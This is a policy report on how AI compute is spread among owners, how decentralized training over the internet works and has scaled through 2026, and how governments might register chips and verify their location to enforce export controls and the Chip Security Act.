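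Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and about 18 percent to the rest of the world. An earlier survey by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, found 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. It also found that companies' share of the compute in large AI clusters rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind.

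The use of AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of what was running. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, advertising and recommendation systems, scientific models and many other uses. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies began with 20 percent of the total and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, they would be using about 80 percent within five years. Although this is only an illustration, it suggests that a world of many small developers is becoming less likely.

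Much less is known about small data centers and consumer chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from five designers, so the 20 million figure excludes gaming cards. Epoch AI's ownership data put a significant minority of chips under "Other" and leave out chips smuggled into China. Pilz and colleagues included only clusters with at least 1 percent of the leading cluster's performance, which by early 2025 meant roughly 2,000 H100s. A university with a few hundred chips therefore does not appear as an owner in any of these datasets.

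The known totals set a rough ceiling on how much compute small owners hold. About 6 million H100-equivalents lay outside the five largest owners at the end of 2025. Subtracting Colossus removes about half a million, and Chinese owners account for about 2 million more if they held most of the 10 percent that went to China. The remaining 3 to 4 million include CoreWeave, other neoclouds and governments, so small owners must hold less than that, probably far less. The ceiling is still about twice what OpenAI was using, so these holdings could matter if anyone combined a large part of them.

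### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on what scattered hardware can do when combined. As of December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Epoch AI thought frontier-scale training over the internet was probably feasible, but that its organizers were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. If that is right, a government that monitors only large owners will still see the most capable models being trained. It will miss some less capable models, however, and Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models a rule aimed at large data centers can cover.

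The two sides would also disagree less if governments could track small holdings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years, if they made a serious effort and installed special hardware there. The finding does not cover machines outside data centers. Rahman's remedy also requires a registry covering a large fraction of existing chips, including old ones whose owners never expected to report them.

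Intermediaries might make it unnecessary to watch every owner. Small owners buy from resellers, keep their machines in other companies' buildings and rent out spare capacity through online marketplaces. If those businesses checked their customers and shared what they learned, reports from a few dozen of them might cover ten thousand owners. Heim and Pilz rely on this approach for large cloud companies, which have the staff and records to do it. It is much less certain that a small reseller or a marketplace run by software could do the same.

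Finally, falling costs may let small owners train models with dangerous capabilities. Rahman uses annual growth rates of 1.37 times for the computing power a dollar buys and three times for the efficiency of training methods. Together, these would cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of about four each year, so a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost less than $100,000 in five years. The leading developers would have moved far ahead by then. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind and defenses improve in the meantime.

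Some of those capabilities are already cheap. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 found ways to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Someone who downloads a model like that has no training run to report and doesn't need a large cluster.

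## How large a model scattered hardware can train together

Owners who want to train a new model together usually have to connect their machines over the ordinary internet. The largest such run with published results, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's notification threshold and half the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. But the compute used in the largest decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Whether these runs keep growing depends partly on how well training works over slow connections and partly on how many chips their organizers can gather.

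### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many machines by data parallelism. Each group of machines holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of text to compute a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. The groups average their gradients and apply the same correction before starting the next batch. This keeps the copies identical, but the groups have to exchange a list as long as the model at every step.

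Epoch AI works out what that would mean for a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, over connections of 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. With 32 bits per number, sending and receiving one gradient takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek v3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which took about 235,000 steps. At eight days per step, the exchanges would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange could last no more than ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

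Data centers avoid this problem with very fast links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers, more than a thousand times the speed of the home connection in the example.

Ordinary training also stops whenever one participant stops, because nobody can start the next step until everyone has finished the current one. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, but it could swap in spare machines and restart from a saved copy of the model. When people lend their own hardware over the internet, one of them may leave every few minutes and never come back.

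### How low-communication training works

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, reduces how often the sites communicate. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, usually between 30 and 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
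4. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the starting copy, adding some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every site takes the updated copy and begins again.

The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies drift apart between exchanges. But in the DiLoCo paper, quality fell only slightly when the copies trained for 500 local steps at a time. In the DeepSeek example, exchanging changes once every 500 steps would reduce 5,000 years of communication to ten years.

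The sites can also send less each time. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 would bring the ten years down to about 15 months. Sending only the largest changes saves more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each participant divided most of its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants saved what they had not sent and added it to later rounds, so small changes that were consistently in the same direction eventually added up to one large enough to send.

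A further refinement sends one part of the model at a time while the chips continue training, which hides much of the remaining delay.

Nobody has shown that all these savings work together on a model as large as DeepSeek v3. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model and estimated that keeping the chips busy half the time takes links of 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 1.7 gigabits per second with DiLoCo at 300 local steps. A home connection would still be almost 30 times too slow without compression, though many businesses could buy a fast enough line.

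DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so few people could join. Eight cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, so a gaming card can help train a model far too large for its own memory. Each machine processes a piece of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next machine, and corrections later travel back along the same chain. However, the machines must communicate for every small piece of text, not just once a round. Cruz's team at Macrocosmos, a startup, used compression to cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

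Larger models are in one respect easier to train across scattered machines. As a model's layers get wider, the data passing between machines grows in proportion to the width, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing. Toth and Oprisa reduce communication further by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so that blocks don't need to exchange results during training. They have tried this only on small text models, and in their simulations quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived on time.

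### Why reinforcement learning disperses more easily

In reinforcement learning, most of the chip time goes into generating the model's attempts at its practice tasks. The machines doing this don't need to communicate with each other. Each uses a copy of the model that can be two to five updates out of date, so it can keep working while a new version downloads. It sends back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

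Prime Intellect used this approach for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters, and let anyone contribute. More than 800 machines or groups of machines generated attempts. The company discarded any set of attempts that all earned the same score, because the model could learn nothing from comparing them. It therefore needed more attempts, and the scattered machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model.

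INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing open model whose expensive early training someone else had already paid for. Improving an existing model this way may be the most practical way for small owners to work on capable models. Epoch AI expects large developers to devote much of their future compute to reinforcement learning and generating training data, both of which are easier to divide than training on text. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, on a central cluster.

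### What the published runs achieved

DiLoCo and its first open imitation were used to train models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) then described a model about nine times as large, trained on machines lent by companies and individuals, many of whom are listed in the acknowledgments by their online nicknames. The table lists the main runs since then. Most compute figures are calculated at six operations per parameter per token, but Pluralis measured its own.

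| Run | Model and data | Training compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors, up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | 33% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) | 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Not comparable | Open to anyone, over 800 nodes | Built on QwQ-32B |
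| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone, about 17 participants at a time and at least 70 in all | 67% on MMLU |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026) | 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² | Google alone, in 8 groups of chips | Matched ordinary training |
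| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²² | Pluralis, plus about 60 outside machines at a time and 330 in all | Slightly behind a centralized run |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion parameters, 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Macrocosmos, with 48 rented A100 chips | Short technical test |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25 percent. Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a centrally trained model from 2023 that got 66 percent, while using a little over half as much compute. However, LLaMA-2-70B did better on several other tests, and Covenant-72B benefited from newer, more carefully filtered training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison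 imperfect. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Covenant-72B showed that slow connections need not waste much time. Its participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had needed about eight minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of training.

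Pluralis's run is better evidence about small owners. It admitted only consumer and workstation graphics cards, plus one data-center card of similar power, and most contributors used ordinary internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. When many dropped out at once about two-thirds of the way through, training recovered without anyone intervening. For each unit of rated chip speed, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s. Avraham and colleagues also compared its learning curve with that of a central run using the same compression. The central run did slightly better, but the comparison covered a little under half of the training and does not show whether the compression itself hurt learning.

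The network's combined rated speed was equal to that of only about 40 H100s. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model on its own machines, which supplied 30 percent of that speed. It also had four machines working on each of the five middle parts. If those were as fast as its other machines, the company supplied more than half of the total. An earlier Pluralis run trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on over 1,700 consumer-grade cards, so larger networks are possible.

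Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but provides the least evidence of what scattered owners can train. Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips, in five American data centers, and stopped training after about two days because of the cost. The chips trained at about 65 percent of the speed they would have reached in one place, but at 9,000 tokens per second they would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. The company's first public attempt, a 15-billion-parameter run in June 2025, failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks by participants.

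*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method in which eight groups of chips train at their own pace while a central program merges their work. Models with up to 9 billion parameters performed as well as conventionally trained ones, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. The method can also use spare chips at distant sites. When the team doubled the number of chips for part of a run, training took 25 percent less time, while the ordinary method was no faster with the extra chips. Google owned all the hardware, so the training was distributed but not decentralized.

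Each of these runs had an organizer. In each round of Covenant-72B, a program called a validator scored contributions and determined whose work counted. Pluralis ran a gatekeeper that admitted machines and assigned them layers.

### The price of adding more copies

Training usually becomes a little less efficient as more sites train their own copies of the model. Charles and colleagues trained models with one, two, four and eight copies on the same total amount of text and compared their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. At 4 and 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training, and four did slightly worse.

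Those percentages look small, but reducing loss takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, it follows a power law:

8^0.195 ≈ 1.5, and 10,000^0.195 ≈ 6

Ten thousand copies would then need about six times the compute of a centralized run. This estimate extrapolates a long way from eight copies and ignores model size. The compute penalty for eight copies, calculated from the relation between loss and compute in the same experiments, is about 2.2 times at 35 million parameters and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. The penalty for large models might therefore be smaller than the formula implies.

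The problem continues beyond eight copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million parameters and found that every low-communication method got worse as the number of copies rose. A better way of merging the copies recovered some of the loss, though the improvement may shrink for larger models. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces part of the problem to the small share of each batch that each copy receives, which leaves it less information for setting the size of its next adjustment.

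The evidence also conflicts on how long large models can train between exchanges. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerated long intervals better, in tests of up to 300 steps. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), an interval of 1,000 steps barely affected a model of 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, so size may not be the only reason. Still, it is not safe to assume that larger models can always train longer between exchanges.

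Splitting each copy of the model across a chain of machines lets far more owners take part without adding copies. If 10,000 machines formed 100 chains, each holding one copy, the same formula would give a penalty of about 2.5 instead of 6. The chains would lose some speed in passing results between machines, as Pluralis's and Macrocosmos's did.

### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened in 2026

The thousandfold gap that Epoch AI found between decentralized and frontier training runs in December 2025 had been narrowing. Since 2020, decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close around 2031, in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's own calculation. This assumes that organizers could find enough chips to keep expanding their runs.

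Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Twentyfold growth from the top of that range would have produced a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, just over the EU's notification threshold. The largest decentralized run published in 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B, which used one twenty-fifth of that amount. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, which only matches the growth rate of frontier runs. If leading developers kept to their earlier pace, the gap between frontier and decentralized runs is now several thousandfold.

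One slow year does not disprove the five-year trend, which rests on so few projects that a single large run could restore it. Someone may also be training a larger model without having published anything yet.

Epoch AI's technical forecast has proved more accurate. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1's organizers could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections by compressing their exchanges more, and Covenant-72B was about seven times as large. A model eight times the size would normally be trained on eight times as much text, so Epoch AI expected such a run to use 64 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 because it was trained on roughly the same amount of text. Its participants had enough bandwidth for the larger model but supplied too little computing power to train it for longer.

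### How much hardware organizers could gather

Epoch AI looks to older projects for an idea of how many chips might be available. By its count, the volunteer project Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that would come to:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about twice the EU threshold and similar to the compute behind the leading models of 2023 and early 2024. The estimate is generous, since Long gives a peak half as high and both figures describe a brief surge of volunteering in 2020. Folding@home's machines also worked on separate simulations, so they never had to synchronize a shared model. The comparison fits reinforcement learning better than training on text.

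Spending on Bitcoin mining suggests a much higher figure. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data center of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Like Long's comparison with Bitcoin, this shows only what people might spend if the rewards were as good as Bitcoin's.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It puts the largest one, which was then training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. That speed looks about ten times too high. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens every 21 minutes. With 20 participants, the network's speed works out to about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data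 center. Epoch AI's range of 30 to 3,000 also fits this lower speed.

Figures from the same account give a rough estimate of what a larger run would take. One participant with eight B200s would perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days. Reaching the EU threshold in that time would take about 290 such participants, whose chips would cost $35 million to rent at Cruz's price. The formula for the copying penalty suggests that a run with 290 copies of the model would do only as well as a centralized run a third of its size. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the largest that Epoch AI counted in 2025, would need about 17,000 participants and $2 billion in chip rental.

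A run at the EU threshold therefore looks possible for a well-funded network. But people with eight B200s can rent them out, so organizers have to offer a comparable reward. Contributors to Covenant-72B earned tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards participants for supplying computing power. Even so, fewer people took part than planned, and the organizers had to extend the training schedule.

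Pluralis, by contrast, had to turn people away. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and those at 404 of them never got in, because the company admitted only about 60 machines at a time to keep training stable. So more small owners are willing to take part than current methods can use. Even together, though, they have little computing power. If each of the 612 had contributed one of the fastest cards Pluralis allowed, the total would have equaled the computing power of about 310 H100s.

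However, decentralized networks can produce much better models without growing. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's will by 2029 produce a model as capable as one that would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

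## Tracking chips that belong to many owners

To know in advance who could join a decentralized training run, a government would have to know who holds the chips. The United States has no register of them. Nvidia knows its first buyers, but the chips often can't be traced further. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) exaggerates this gap in saying of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". The evidence on tracking is mainly about exports, because most people working on the problem want to keep advanced chips out of China, which US export controls have tried to do since 2022. This evidence is still relevant to decentralized ownership, because exported chips often pass through several companies before anyone switches them on.

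### From factory to disposal

The registry entries for one chip might run like this:

1. The designer records the chip when it leaves the factory and names the first buyer.
2. Each company that sells it on reports the sale and the next holder.
3. The end user confirms that the chip has arrived and reports where it is.
4. Any later owner reports a move, a resale or a return for repair.
5. The last owner reports that the chip is scrap, ideally by handing it in.

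Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that the second step can involve a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The last step needs proof because an owner could otherwise write off a chip on paper and quietly sell it.

A narrower version could begin with chips sold abroad. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that sellers report exports, reexports and changes of ownership to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. CNAS thinks BIS could require these reports under its existing powers.

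Even the first entry, the most dependable, can be wrong, because a manufacturer can record every chip but list the wrong customer. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

When chips are sold in smaller lots, the same error rate produces more false reports, each covering fewer chips. Suppose a million chips each change hands four times, and 1 percent of the reports are wrong. If the chips move in lots of 10,000, there are 400 reports and four are wrong. If they move in lots of ten, there are 400,000 reports and 4,000 are wrong. The errors cover about 40,000 chips in both cases, but officials can investigate four bad reports in a week, while 4,000 would keep them busy for years. Smaller lots also make more work for someone assembling a secret cluster, because hiding 10,000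 chips takes a thousand false reports in lots of ten and only one in lots of 10,000.

Spreading chips among many owners need not make a registry less complete on average if small owners report as reliably as large ones, but they probably wouldn't. A cloud company has compliance staff, while a startup with 64 chips may not know it has to report. One remedy is to require reports only from commercial sellers, so that small buyers have nothing to do. The registry would then record the first small owner of each chip but miss later private resales.

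Exempting small holders would cost even less, but it would give large holders a reason to appear small. US export rules had this weakness in 2025. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an exemption that let each firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, with no national limit. Twelve firms could together have imported 20,400 a year. If one person controlled all twelve, a registry of legal owners would still have listed twelve separate owners. Officials can only detect this if they know who controls each company, which requires corporate records as well as chip records.

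A new registry would also have to deal with hardware already in use. Designers' sales records could be used to identify the first buyers. Later owners would have to come forward, or somebody would have to find them.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Location verification tests whether a registry entry is still true. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues against using satellite positioning for this, because people can fake GPS signals and the real ones often don't get through the walls of a data center. The main alternative uses timing. Trusted "landmark" servers around the world send messages to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers measure how long the exchange takes.

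No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies in two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server. It is probably much closer, because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

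*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes how to use the same formula to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 1,950 kilometers away, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 2 × 1,950 ÷ 300 = 13 milliseconds to travel there and back. Any chip that answers the server faster than that is not in China.

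The method works well there because the distance is large. But Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip in Hanoi would have to respond to a local server in less than a millisecond. Ordinary network delays could make a chip fail even if it is where its owner says it is.

The holder of a chip can delay its replies to make it appear farther away, but cannot speed them up to make it appear closer. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server checking its location. A slow reply, or none, leaves the location unknown, because the chip could be in China, behind a bad router, or in storage.

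A smuggler could still fake a chip's location by copying its secret key to a machine in Singapore and letting that machine answer. Anyone who owns a chip has the physical access needed to try. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

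Timed signals are also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS suggested combining it with a central chip registry, which is essential for tracking ownership. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a demonstration in which a startup used pings to Google data centers to locate an H100 to within 500 kilometers. That is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not to distinguish two companies in the same city, so location checks would not detect a sale of chips from one to the other.

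Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the related objection that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Telling these cases apart would require a record of the chip's holder and customer.

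### What CSET compared

In a 2026 CSET study, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged whether each way of checking a chip's location was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and three kinds of automatic geolocation: satellite positioning, timed signals, and inference from the networks a chip connects to.

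Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria, currently only those two.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, timed signals detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The scenarios are based on assumptions rather than observations of real smugglers, but because the result held in all of them, it doesn't depend on one particular guess about prices. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use timed signals plus a small number of inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

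Feldgoise still says that timed signals have "serious limitations". Some come from the physics described above, and others from the hardware. The most practical version relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that holds its keys. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET found that not all export-controlled chips have one. Of the three ways CSET studied to add the signing function, software is the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but doesn't help with chips already in use. CSET recommended the third, firmware, which is the built-in code that controls a chip, as a compromise.

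R Street Institute argues that tracking chips this way would create new weaknesses, by opening a network path into the most protected part of the chip and by setting up 39 to 500 landmark servers that attackers could overload. The first risk depends on the chip's design. A chip that only signs a short message for its host computer to pass on exposes much less than one that takes instructions from outside. Attacking the servers would mostly cause missing or late replies. That could give officials more false alarms than they can handle, but it wouldn't make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore.

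Both approaches have gaps. A chip in transit or in a warehouse cannot answer a ping, and Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, proposes layering several methods to narrow this gap. An inspector can visit a warehouse, count the chips and note the name on the door. But inspections need to be a surprise because, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a holder who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive.

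### The same chips at thousands of sites

CSET's comparison is about finding diverted exports. Spreading the same hardware over more sites would widen the cost gap between the two methods.

Take a million chips, either at 50 sites with 20,000 each or at 10,000 sites with 100 each. Suppose an inspector wants a 95 percent chance of noticing if one in twenty of a site's chips has gone. At a large site it is enough to check 59 chips at random:

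0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

At a small site, inspectors would have to check 45 chips, nearly half of those there. Inspecting 50 sites once each would take about 3,000 chip checks, while doing the same at 10,000 small sites would take 450,000. If each visit cost $5,000, an illustrative but plausible figure, the total cost would rise from $250,000 to $50 million.

That is still only $50 for a chip that sold for about $25,000 in 2025. Staff would be harder to find than money. The job would take 100 inspectors making 100 visits a year each, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports tighter chip controls, says BIS already lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

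Officials could inspect only a random sample of the 10,000 small sites. If 5 percent of the sites were cheating, visits to 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one offender. A government could learn cheaply whether small owners as a group were honest, but it would not identify most of the cheaters.

Timed signals scale better because the number of landmark servers needed depends on geography, and a server in Singapore can check chips in one building or in a thousand. The follow-up work still grows with the number of sites. If 1 percent of sites stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, officials would have to call one site every two months if there were 50 sites, and a hundred sites a month if there were 10,000. Small owners' sites would probably stop responding more often. In Pluralis's 2026 training run, each place in the network lost its machine about once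 every four days. A machine can leave a run without going offline, but these departures suggest how irregularly people make small machines available.

A rule could allow for this by requiring one good reply from each chip every month, but a smuggler would then have up to a month before anyone noticed.

Tracking costs also depend on whether the number of sites grows with the number of owners. A hundred owners who keep their servers in one rented hall need a hundred registry entries but only one inspection, and the hall's operator can respond when a machine stops reporting. A single company with a hundred small sites needs one registry entry but a hundred inspections. A government that wanted wide ownership and cheap tracking would therefore prefer that small owners house their machines together, which people worried about seizures and censorship want to avoid.

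### What smugglers have shown

Nobody has yet run a registry of thousands of small AI chip owners. The closest existing test of tracking chips across many holders is chip smuggling into China, though the people involved were trying to avoid detection.

Feldgoise's interview with Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, as much compute as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. For 2024 alone, CNAS reported evidence of tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and the Center for AI Safety gives an estimate of 140,000, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

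These numbers are very uncertain. Justice Department indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS used statistical models to estimate how much remained hidden. As Feldgoise explains, the total depends heavily on the hidden share. If 50 percent is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90 percent is hidden, it is ten times as much.

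If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right and they were about as fast as H100s, smugglers took around 2 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. But most chips went to the United States or legally to China, where nobody needed to smuggle them. The smuggled chips equal about a tenth of what went to the rest of the world, perhaps 3.6 million H100-equivalents, although some may have left from American warehouses. As Scher and colleagues argue, the absolute number matters more than either share.

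The routes chips take reveal more about ownership than the totals do. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership structure behind an importer that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. CNAS, citing press reports, describes another case in which one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

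In these smuggling cases, a few large traffickers hid behind layers of companies, and the number of times the chips changed hands helped them more than the number of final holders did. Some of the remedy therefore lies with distributors and resellers. The cases are weaker evidence of how a registry would work among a thousand universities and startups, most of which have nothing to hide and would be more likely to forget a form than falsify one. However, a price of $50,000 per H100, servers included, might tempt a few of them to sell.

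US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers work well for following a pallet of servers bound for a suspect buyer, but poorly for following chips that leave a reseller a few at a time or learning where a chip goes after someone unpacks it.

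More prosecutions are likely. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that the Justice Department has made enforcing the chip controls a strategic priority. But indictments come after the chips are gone, so members of Congress want the chips to report their location.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Foster co-sponsored it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. That version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

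The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It doesn't have to be a timed signal, and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site would count. The Commerce Department would decide what to require, and the text requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". If industry pressured the department, it could settle for scheduled audits, which Rehman thinks would be easy to evade.

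Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move in July, along with two other export control measures aimed at China. By October the House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a December 3 Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package. His support removed one obstacle but did not settle whether the final text would include the act, or in what form.

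Chip companies have consistently objected to the tracking requirements. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called them "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer adds that Nvidia worries more about losing the trust of foreign customers, who may not distinguish a chip that reports its location from one with a hidden off switch. In March 2026, the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

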